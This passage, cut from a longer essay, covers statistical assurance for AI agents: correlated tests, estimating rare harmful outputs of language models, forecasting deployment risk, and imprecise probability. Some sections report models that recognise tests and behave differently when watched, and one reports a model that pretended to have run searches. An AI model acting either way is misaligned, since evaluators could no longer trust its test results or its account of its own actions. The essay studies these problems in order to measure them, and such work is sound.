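Every figure so far assumes that the tests are independent. The simplest way to violate this assumption with AI agents is to run the same task several times. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) describes a rule that an agent never broke in 456 runs. If the runs are independent, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is 0.66%. But the runs covered only 114 tasks, and an agent that handles a task correctly once will probably do so again. Counting tasks instead of runs gives a limit of 2.6%.

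In that example the analyst knows about the link and can correct for it. A possible link that the analyst can't rule out is harder to deal with. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two unknown numbers, the failure probability x and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. The tests are independent if λ equals x. If λ is larger, failures come in clusters, and so do successes. When λ is 1, the first result repeats forever, so a system that fails in slightly more than 1 use in 10,000 has a probability of just under 0.9999 of passing every test, however many there are.

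Real tests can come close to this extreme. The test cases may all be of a kind that the software handles well, or the program that checks the answers may be unable to detect a certain failure. Running more tests of the same kind, with the same checker, would reveal neither problem.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao calculate how doubt about whether tests are independent weakens the evidence from passing them. In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests, and the assessor had some confidence beforehand that its failure probability was at most 0.00001. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, they can be 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.000047. If they allow a 0.35% chance that the results are positively correlated, that limit rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

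Such a small doubt has this effect because a claim with 99% confidence allows only 1% doubt in total, and passing every test increases the doubt. A system that has a 10% failure probability but perfectly linked results, so that its tests all pass or all fail together, passes all 100,000 tests with probability 0.9. A good system, with independent results and a failure probability of 0.00001, passes them all with probability 0.37. A clean record is therefore more than twice as likely from the bad system as from the good one.

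Passing more tests can therefore reduce confidence. The good system has only a 0.005% chance of passing a million tests, while the linked one still has a 90% chance. If an assessor gives any weight to positive links, the guaranteed confidence rises with the number of passes, peaks, and then falls towards zero. A justified belief that the software may have no faults prevents this fall, because faultless software is also certain to pass every test. That belief may be reasonable for a simple reactor protection system, but not for a system that depends on machine learning. A few failures can also prevent the fall, because a failure followed by passes shows that the results aren't perfectly linked. With enough later passes, confidence can then approach certainty, provided the assessor's prior belief in links was weak enough.

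### A prior that nobody holds

The obvious objection is that nobody believes the worst prior. It gives the system a 90% chance of failing at a rate of exactly 0.00001, a 10% chance of failing at exactly 0.000082, and no chance of any other rate. The second rate also depends on how much testing was done, which an opinion about software shouldn't. If the testers had stopped after 1,000 passes, it would have been 0.00026.

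Salako and Muhammad agree that these priors "do not represent the assessor's beliefs *per se*". The assessor's beliefs are the constraints, here the single statement about 0.00001, and the worst prior is just the one in the set that gives the minimum. Salako and Zhao add that the assessor has no evidence against the worst prior, or at least has not stated any, and so can't dismiss what follows from it.

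This reply works for the claim the method makes. If a 0.881 chance of success is good enough, the assessor can accept the system without arguing about the shape of the prior, since every prior that fits the statement gives at least that much. The reply works less well when the guarantee is too low, because the assessor can't tell whether the system is doubtful or whether the low figure comes from a prior they would have excluded if asked. Rejecting every such system means following a maximin rule, which judges each option by its worst case. Adopting that rule is a choice about how to act and doesn't follow from the evidence.

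An assessor who finds the worst prior implausible can say what is wrong with it and add that as a constraint. Suppose they can also justify 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.00002. Half of the remaining 10% of the probability must then lie between 0.00001 and 0.00002, and the guaranteed chance of 10,000 further successes rises from 0.881 to 0.889. Raising the original confidence from 90% to 99% would increase the guarantee more, to 0.903, but the assessor would need evidence from outside the 10,000 tests.

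## How well can rare failures of language models be measured?

The calculations in the last section use only whether the system passed each test, but evaluators can get more information from a language model. The model picks each token at random according to probabilities it computes, so an evaluator can sample thousands of answers to the same prompt. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can also calculate the exact probability of any particular answer. Researchers have used both methods to estimate failure probabilities that would take far too long to measure by ordinary testing.

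### One prompt, ten thousand answers

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models trained to refuse such requests. None of the requests used a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around that training. The researchers first generated one "greedy" answer to each request by choosing the most likely token at every step. They then drew 10,000 random answers to each request, and another model judged whether each was harmful.

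| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with a harmful answer within 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Someone who tried each request once would have concluded that Llama-3.1-8B almost always refuses. A request with a harm probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, so the last column roughly counts the requests with at least that harm probability.

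At this scale the judge's mistakes matter. If it wrongly marked 1 harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, it would flag 63% of the requests that a model always handles safely. Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires a judge with a much lower false alarm rate. Angell and colleagues accept that such judges make mistakes and that a capable enough model could produce harmful answers that the judge misses.

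### Importance sampling

Repeated sampling is a slow way to measure a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, since 500 answers have a 95% chance of including no harmful one. Importance sampling draws answers from a different source, where harmful answers are common, and then corrects for the difference. Angell and colleagues use an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

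Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the altered one does. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge calls x harmful and 0 if not. The estimate from k answers x₁, …, xₖ is

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

This is correct on average because the altered model produces x with probability q(x), so x contributes q(x) × h(x) × p(x)/q(x) = h(x) × p(x) to the average. Summing over all possible answers gives the original model's probability of a harmful answer.

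Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely from it as from the original. About 250 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, and each gets a weight of 1/5,000, so the estimate is 250/5,000/500, or 1 in 10,000. The estimate's typical error is about 4.5% of its value, and plain sampling would need 5 million answers to be as accurate. Real weights are much more uneven, which makes the gain smaller. Angell and colleagues matched estimates from 10,000 plain samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked on harmless prompts, for measuring how often two of the models flattered the user or made up facts.

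Plain sampling with 10,000 answers can't confirm estimates much smaller than 1 in 10,000. Even at that probability, a run contains one harmful answer on average and often none. Some published estimates are far lower, down to 5 in a trillion, and no one has checked those by plain sampling.

An importance-sampling estimate can also be badly wrong without any sign of it. Suppose the original model gives a second kind of harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, but the altered model gives that kind only once in 10,000. A run of 500 answers will probably contain none of them, so the estimate stays near 1 in 10,000 when the true rate is 11 in 10,000. About one run in 20 will include such an answer, and its large weight will push the estimate to about 2%. The estimates are right on average over many runs, but an evaluator usually has only one run.

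An earlier study of much simpler models provides better evidence that the method works at very low probabilities. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used models with one, two or four layers. They varied the prompt instead of the answer, drawing prompts from exactly specified distributions, such as random strings of hexadecimal characters, and studied how often the model's top choice for the next token was a particular token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts from each distribution to find the true probabilities, and chose target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then tested how well each method could estimate these probabilities from only 65,536 runs.

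Importance sampling did best. Another approach, which fits a distribution to values inside the model and extrapolates to the rare cases, did worse but still better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the rare output, which may be too hard for some failures. Their task was also easier than measuring harm, because a computer can check a single token without a judge.

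### Extrapolating to deployment scale

Developers also need to know how a model will respond to far more prompts than they can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's answer shows a specified behavior. The paper uses the largest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the largest one in a big deployment.

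Suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. With ten times as many prompts, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. If each further tenfold increase shrinks it by the same factor, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have an exponent of 2.67, which is a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 will have about 1.7%. In symbols, if Q(n) is the level that only 1 prompt in n exceeds, then

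−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

Jones and colleagues fit the constants c and k to the ten largest elicitation probabilities in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives fairly general conditions under which the tail of a distribution takes one of three forms, and this formula corresponds to one of them. The theory doesn't establish whether a particular test is large enough for the formula to hold.

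Most of the tests used Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models and requests for information about dangerous substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings for forecasting the worst prompt, including some that started from only 100 prompts, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest, were too low 72% of the time.

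Most of these forecasts concern the probability of one exact harmful sentence. This probability takes little compute to calculate, but it leaves out answers that give the same information in different words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a key term. In three cases out of four, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would have more than a 50% chance of producing such an answer.

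Forecasts from so few values are sensitive to luck. In the example above, lowering the probability for the worst of the 1,000 test prompts from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ would reduce the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 1.7% to 0.03%. Fitting ten values instead of two reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The study's longest forecasts covered three orders of magnitude more prompts than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but going from 1,000 to a billion is an increase of six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked a forecast that long.

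### Whose prompts?

The forecasts also assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Small differences in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. They estimated that Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of responding harmfully to a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the worst of the 25 rewordings, which meant much the same thing. The worst of 25 exaggerates the typical shift, but a deployed model will receive all of these wordings and many more.

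If 1 in 1,000 of the people who ask this question used the worse wording, and everyone else used the original, the overall harm probability would be about 0.019%, or 200 times the estimate for the original. If we know only that the share is between 0 and 1%, the overall probability is between about 1 in a million and 0.19%. Sampling more answers to either wording won't narrow this range, because the uncertainty is about how often people use the worse wording.

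One response is to estimate the harm probability of many prompts and use the distribution to predict the worst cases among new prompts. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Angell and colleagues randomly split their 7,725 reworded prompts and used 30% of them to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good accuracy. Because the split was random, rewordings of nearly every request appeared in both groups. The experiment therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but it didn't test the method on new kinds of request.

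*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of prompt distribution matters. Its method doesn't need the weights of the model under test. It turns random numbers into prompts by a fixed rule, based on how a second "surrogate" model represents tokens. The researchers run 1,000 of these prompts, keep the 10% with the most extreme answers, and generate variations whose answers are at least as extreme. They repeat this until enough answers pass a chosen threshold. Each round contributes a factor of 0.1, so if 30% of the prompts pass after two rounds, the estimated probability of passing is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

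Eshra and colleagues applied the method to runaway answers of at least 20,000 tokens and to extreme repetition, which waste computing power but are not harmful in the sense of the earlier studies. With one surrogate, the estimated chance of a runaway answer was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning settings. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, it was 54.5% when the model served as its own surrogate and 0.93% when a small Qwen model did. Each figure is correct for a different set of prompts, so neither is the model's true failure rate. The researchers tell readers to treat their probabilities as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

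### Replaying real conversations

A developer that has already deployed an earlier model can use real prompts instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then wrote the next reply, and an automated grader counted misbehavior in 20 categories. After a model's release, the researchers checked their forecasts by running the same grader on its real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

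OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases, the actual rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, and OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts predicted it in 7.

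The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best test, because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes, though after the model's release. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

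To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations, which kept users' requests the same. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated setup and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, which suggests that better engineering could make the forecasts considerably more accurate.

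According to OpenAI, the simulation can't detect failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Engineering won't remove the limit on detecting rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations, but it would happen about 100 times a day in a service that handles a billion conversations daily.

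The limit is higher for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed in advance. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that occurred at least 10 times in their sample of about 700,000 replies. A kind with a true rate of 1 in 35,000, or 0.00286%, would occur 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times. If the assumption holds, the audit can rule out new kinds that are at least this common. The researchers allowed for up to ten new kinds, which keeps the total chance of missing any of them within 5%.

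They suggest oversampling the riskier conversations to reach rarer failures, then correcting for the oversampling, which would apply importance sampling to real prompts. Even then, the results would describe conversations with the previous model, and this study left out business customers, software that calls the model directly, and conversations with attached files.

### When a model recognizes the test

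Another advantage of replayed conversations over purpose-built tests is that they look like ordinary use. Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of the model's behavior as coming from a test or from real use. The copies classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with only 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones.

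Suppose a model fails with probability *a* when it recognizes a test and with probability *b* when it takes the situation for real use. If it recognizes every test, the results give information only about *a*, and a record of 10,000 passes is as likely if *b* is 1 as if *b* is 0. Statisticians call *b* unidentified in this case, meaning that more data of the same kind would not narrow it down. If the model recognizes 99% of the tests, only about 100 of the 10,000 passes are informative about *b*. The 95% upper limit on *b* is then about 3%, compared with 0.03% if the model recognized none of the tests.

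This problem arises only if recognizing a test changes the model's behavior, and a model that can label a transcript correctly when asked may not act differently as a result. Evaluators often look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but these can be misleading. Montoya, Haskins and Adams worked with models trained to use a harmless coding habit more often in tests than in ordinary use (*Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*).

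When researchers reworked the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test, the difference remained, at 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in another. Reasoning that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the test had no effect. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary models behave this way, because these models were deliberately trained to do so.

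Newer models may also recognize tests more often but mention them less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two of Anthropic's models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

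Test results can err in either direction, so adding a safety margin to them is not a simple fix. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it infers that actions in a simulation have no consequences. The kind of test it infers may also matter. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its safety. The size of the overall effect is still in dispute. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

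### The uses that tests miss

New tasks, unexpected wordings and recognizable tests all leave some real uses that the tests don't represent. Let δ be the share of such uses, p the failure rate in the uses that the tests do represent, and u the failure rate in the rest. The overall failure rate is

(1 − δ)p + δu

The tests provide no information about u, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall rate therefore lies between

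(1 − δ)p and (1 − δ)p + δ

Statisticians call this a contamination model because an unknown source contaminates a share δ of the cases. The distributions it allows form a credal set, and the two limits are the lower and upper probabilities of failure.

After 10,000 passes, p is at most 0.0003 with 95% confidence. If the tests miss 1% of uses, the upper limit on the overall rate is 0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01, or about 1.03%. Further tests of the same kind hardly lower it:

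| Tests passed | Limit on p | Overall limit if δ = 1% | Overall limit if δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.03% | 0.13% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 1.003% | 0.103% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 1.0003% | 0.1003% |

To claim an overall failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 after 10,000 passed tests, the developers would have to show that their tests miss no more than about 0.07% of uses.

Recognizable tests can make the bound almost useless. If GPT-5.2 recognized every standard test as a test and about 95% of real use as real, and we knew nothing about whether recognition affects its behavior, δ and the upper limit would both be about 95%. Using replayed conversations mostly removes this source of δ, because copies of the model flagged them as tests about as often as they flagged real conversations.

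Few people would expect a system to fail every time in the uses that its tests missed. But if the developers can find those uses, a small number of tests will replace the worst-case assumption with evidence. Thirty passes there would limit u to about 10%, and the overall limit would fall from 1.03% to about 0.13%. That is a far greater improvement than 990,000 more tests of the old kind would bring. (Both limits now have to hold, so the combined confidence is at least 90% instead of 95%.)

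Developers can also estimate δ by drawing a random sample of real conversations and checking whether the tests include anything similar. If all 3,000 conversations in a sample have a counterpart, δ is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. Deciding what counts as similar is difficult. Someone comparing the two versions of the question about xenophobic attitudes would surely have matched them, even though Phi-4's estimated harm probability was about 200,000 times as high for one as for the other.

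## Is a single prior enough?

The upper limits in the last section allow for an agent that fails every time in the uses its tests missed. Many Bayesians would instead put a probability distribution over the unknown failure rate in those uses. If the tests miss 1% of uses and the distribution has a mean of 5%, the missed uses add 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure probability, compared with 1 point in the worst case.

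### Averaging over the unknown probability

A precise Bayesian writes down a prior for whatever is unknown, updates it on the evidence, and averages over the remaining uncertainty to get one probability for each outcome. They then choose the action with the best expected result. This method always produces an answer, and its answers to different questions about the same system are consistent. People using it can start from different priors. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person has a single precise probability for every claim, but allows that two such people may assign different probabilities given the same evidence.

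The main worry about averaging is that it hides how much we know. Suppose assessors know that one system fails with probability 0.00001 on every use. They are unsure about a second system, which they give a 99% chance of never failing and a 1% chance of failing with probability 0.001 on every use. Averaging gives both systems the same probability of failing on a single use, 0.00001.

| | Known system | Uncertain system |
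|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure on the next use | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Expected failures in 10,000 uses | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 uses | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Expected failures in 10,000 uses, if there are any | 1.05 | 10 |
| Failure probability after one observed failure | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Failure probability after 10,000 passes | 0.00001 | About 1 in 2 billion |

The two systems have the same average failure probability, but which one is preferable depends on the harm. If each failure adds the same amount of damage, the expected damage is equal. If the first failure is a catastrophe that ends everything, the system with the known failure probability is almost ten times as dangerous. Testing is also much more useful for the system with the uncertain probability, because 10,000 tests would nearly settle which kind of system it is.

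A Bayesian can calculate every number in the table from the full prior, so the example is a good reason to report more than the mean, but not an objection to using priors. Philosophers call a probability resilient if new evidence would hardly change it. The full prior shows that the probability of 0.00001 is resilient for the known system and fragile for the uncertain one.

### Where does the prior come from?

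Justifying the 1% is harder. Elga defends precise probabilities, but he gives an example of evidence that doesn't seem to support any. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is it that the next object is toothpaste? There are no statistics on such bags and no symmetry to reason from, and 18% seems no better or worse supported than 54% or 91%.

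Walley and Levi both think that such evidence supports no single number, and that more thought or a faster computer would not produce one. The philosopher James Joyce agrees, calling imprecise degrees of belief "the proper response to unspecific evidence" in a passage that Elga quotes.

An old way to get a prior from ignorance is to spread probability evenly over the possibilities, but the result depends on how someone describes them. Suppose an assessor knows only that an agent fails between once in 100 uses and once in 10,000. Spreading probability evenly over the failure probability gives a 91% chance that it is above 1 in 1,000. Spreading it evenly over the average number of uses per failure lowers that chance to 9%, even though the two quantities carry the same information, each being one divided by the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a real example of such a pair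 from climate science, the time that ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls out.

Some default priors, such as Jeffreys' prior from the section on clean tests, avoid this problem by giving equivalent results under either description. But statisticians have proposed many defaults, and Martin (2025) notes in *Possibilistic inferential models*, a review of an alternative approach, that there is still no general agreement on which, if any, is right. The choice matters most after tests without a failure, as the earlier comparison of three priors showed.

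A regulator who doesn't share a developer's prior needs a reason to accept safety results that depend on it. A subjective Bayesian would say that a prior expresses an opinion and doesn't have to follow from the evidence. That position is reasonable for someone who makes a decision and bears its consequences, but it gives the regulator little reason to accept the developer's results.

An assessor who uses a set of priors makes fewer commitments than one who uses a single prior, but still has to choose and defend the limits of the set, which can look as arbitrary as a single number. The assessor can't avoid this choice by admitting every prior, because no amount of testing would then support a guarantee, as in conservative Bayesian inference. Walley accepted this and regarded complete ignorance as a trivial state of little practical use.

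### Known and unknown chances

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a pattern of choices that no single prior can explain. As in Iyengar's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others in an unknown mix of two colors, here blue and yellow. Someone will draw one ball, and each of four bets pays the same prize:

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1/3 |
| 2 | Blue | 0 to 2/3 |
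| 3 | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| 4 | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. If they are trying to maximize their chance of winning, the first preference means they think red is more likely than blue. The second means they think blue or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, and therefore that blue is more likely than red. No probabilities satisfy both conditions. A prior over the possible mixes doesn't help, because only its mean matters for a single draw.

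The pattern is easy to explain with a set of probabilities. People who judge each bet by its lowest chance of winning choose bet 1, because 1/3 is higher than 0, and bet 4, because 2/3 is higher than 1/3.

The pattern has appeared in many experiments, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites some in which it was less common than usually thought. A possible alternative explanation is that people in the laboratory suspect the bet is rigged, as a bet with unknown odds may be in everyday life. A Bayesian with a single prior who suspects a rigged urn can make the same choices.

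People who are free to pick their color can also remove the unknown chance by tossing a fair coin to decide between blue and yellow. Their chance of winning is then exactly one third whatever the mix, the same as for a bet on red, so betting on red to avoid the unknown mix gains them nothing. The choices people make in Ellsberg's problem are good evidence that they treat known and unknown chances differently, but don't show whether they should.

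### Elga's two bets

Elga's own argument is about what people with imprecise probabilities would do. Let H be some claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. An agent who cares only about money learns that two bets are coming, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets wins $5 for certain, so refusing both is a mistake. An agent with a precise probability for H never makes this mistake, because at least one bet is always favorable. Bet A is favorable if the probability is below 60%, and Bet B is favorable if it is above 40%.

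Suppose the agent's probability for H is the range from 10% to 80%. The expected value of Bet A then lies between −$5 and $12.50, and the expected value of Bet B lies between −$7.50 and $10. Neither bet is clearly better than doing nothing, so it seems reasonable to refuse each. But an agent who refuses both ends up with nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed $5.

Elga rejects several rules that would prevent this. One has the agent bet as if the probability were 45%, the midpoint of the range. The agent would then value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, but evidence that can't justify a probability of exactly 45% can't justify that price either. Another rule narrows the agent's range after each choice, so that refusing Bet A leaves a range of 60% to 80% and makes Bet B attractive. Elga objects that the same rule would require someone who puts on a raincoat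 to become more confident of rain.

A third suggestion is that refusing Bet A commits the agent to taking Bet B. Elga compares a situation in which Sally has just refused Bet A with one in which nobody offered it to her. In both, Bet B has the same possible payoffs and Sally has the same opinion about rain, and she cares about nothing else. Elga concludes that Sally can't be rationally required to take Bet B in one situation and free to refuse it in the other.

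Elga's *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) acknowledges that one rule Elga originally counted among the failures, maximin, does work. Maximin here means choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Suppose an agent follows this rule and looks ahead. After accepting Bet A, the agent would also take Bet B, because the two together guarantee $5, while Bet A alone could have an expected value of −$5. After refusing Bet A, the agent would refuse Bet B too, because Bet B alone could have an expected value of −$7.50, and would end up with nothing. Accepting Bet A therefore leads to $5 and refusing it leads to $0, so the agent accepts both bets. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* likewise argues that at least one imprecise theory meets a slightly weaker version of Elga's requirement.

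Bradley and Steele go further in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), arguing that Elga's demands on rational choice are too strong. On their view, a rule may permit an agent to refuse both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Elga's reasoning, if it worked, would also show that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a pair of bets.

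The replies refute the claim that rationality requires precise probabilities. But the problem remains in practice, because the maximin agent avoids the loss only by knowing that Bet B is coming. Suppose two teams separately decide whether to add a filter to the same AI agent. One filter saves 15 hours of repairs if most failures come from misread instructions and wastes 10 hours if they don't. The other does the reverse. If the probability that misread instructions cause most failures is between 10% and 80%, and each team judges its own filter by the worst case, neither team adds a filter, even though adding both would be guaranteed to save 5 hours.

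The dispute over Elga's bets is about how to make choices, so its outcome doesn't affect whether a bound holds for every model in a set.

### When evidence widens the range

Evidence can also make an imprecise probability less precise, an effect called dilation. The philosopher Roger White made it well known with a puzzle about a fair coin. Suppose we know nothing about whether a claim X is true. Someone who does know writes "X" on one side of the coin and "not X" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side, then paints over the coin so that nobody can tell which side is heads. They toss the coin, and it lands with "X" showing.

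If X is true, "X" is on the heads side and the coin has landed heads. If X is false, it has landed tails. So the probability of heads now equals the probability of X. It was 1/2 before the toss, but since we know nothing about X, it could now be anything from 0 to 1. The same happens if the coin lands with "not X" showing.

White finds this unacceptable for two reasons. First, the writing on the coin seems to be no evidence of whether it landed heads. Second, if we know before the toss that we will have the range from 0 to 1 however the coin lands, it seems we should have that range already. This second objection relies on the Reflection Principle, by which our present opinions should match what we expect to think later.

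Defenders of sets reply that the writing is irrelevant only if X has a probability of exactly 1/2, and we have no grounds for that number. Each distribution in the set also obeys Reflection. For example, a distribution that gives X a probability of 0.9 gives heads a probability of 0.9 if "X" shows and 0.1 if "not X" shows, which averages to 1/2. Both outcomes produce the same range of probabilities for heads, but a distribution that gives p after one outcome gives 1 − p after the other, so the later opinions are not really the same. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's version of the theory can lead to inconsistent beliefs when combined with Reflection, so its defenders must either reject that principle or accept precise probabilities in White's case.

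Dilation looks much more reasonable in a less artificial example. Suppose testers have planted errors in exactly half of an agent's drafts, and an automatic checker flags some of the drafts. The checker is right equally often about good and bad drafts, but nobody knows how often. A randomly chosen draft has an error with probability 1/2, while a flagged draft has an error with probability equal to the checker's accuracy, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Both probabilities are correct, and it isn't odd to know more about all the drafts than about the flagged ones.

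The effect on decisions is more troubling. Suppose discarding a draft saves 15 minutes if it has an error and wastes 10 minutes if it doesn't. Without the checker, discarding saves 2.5 minutes on average, so a reviewer should do it. After the reviewer sees any verdict from the checker, the worst case for discarding is a loss of 10 minutes, so the maximin rule requires keeping the draft. A reviewer who follows that rule and anticipates this result would give up almost 2.5 minutes per draft to have the checker switched off.

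This can't happen to a precise Bayesian. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, for someone with a single prior, free information never makes decisions worse on average. Elga notes in his correction that maximin, the rule that avoids the problem with his two bets, sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. The reviewer could avoid the loss by deciding in advance to discard every draft and sticking to that plan, but maximin favors abandoning it as soon as a verdict arrives. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine two other solutions, changing the rule for updating sets and ruling out the sets that dilate.

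### Satellites that look safer when tracked badly

Dilation is a problem for sets of distributions, but the most serious recent challenge to single distributions comes from satellite operations, where operators have to decide whether to move a satellite out of the way of an approaching object. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines the usual calculation. Operators estimate how far apart the two objects will be at their closest, assume the error in that estimate follows a bell curve, and compute the probability that the true distance is less than their combined radius.

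Suppose the combined radius R is 10 m and the measured miss distance is zero, so the best estimate is a direct hit. If the position error has a standard deviation of S in each direction, the computed collision probability is

1 − exp(−R²/2S²)

NASA's collision-risk team treated probabilities above 0.00044 as high risk. The last column below shows how often the calculated probability for a real head-on collision would exceed that threshold, given random measurement error.

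| Position error | Computed probability if the measured miss is zero | Chance of flagging a real head-on collision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 11.8% | 99.7% |
| 50 m | 2.0% | 98% |
| 100 m | 0.50% | 91% |
| 200 m | 0.12% | 65% |
| 1,000 m | 0.005% | 0% |

Worse tracking makes the satellite look safer because it spreads the probability over a larger area, so less of it falls inside the fixed region that means a collision. With an error of 1,000 m, the calculated probability of safety is 99.995% when the measurement points to a direct hit, and higher for any other measurement. Once the error exceeds about 340 m, no measurement can reach NASA's threshold. Balch and colleagues report that errors of hundreds of meters are normal, and that errors can reach kilometers for predictions more than a week ahead.

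The arithmetic would be right if the uncertainty were aleatory. If a faulty thruster pushed the satellite in a random direction, a stronger push really would make a collision less likely, but a poor measurement doesn't move the satellite.

### What the false confidence theorem proves

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its opposite must add up to 1. When the data are poor, it makes sense to have little confidence that a collision will happen. But a single distribution must then assign high confidence to "no collision", even though the data give just as little reason to believe that.

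Their theorem covers the usual case of an unknown number with a continuous posterior distribution. Pick any true value θ, any small α, and any probability p below 1. Then there is a claim A that is false when the true value is θ, and for which

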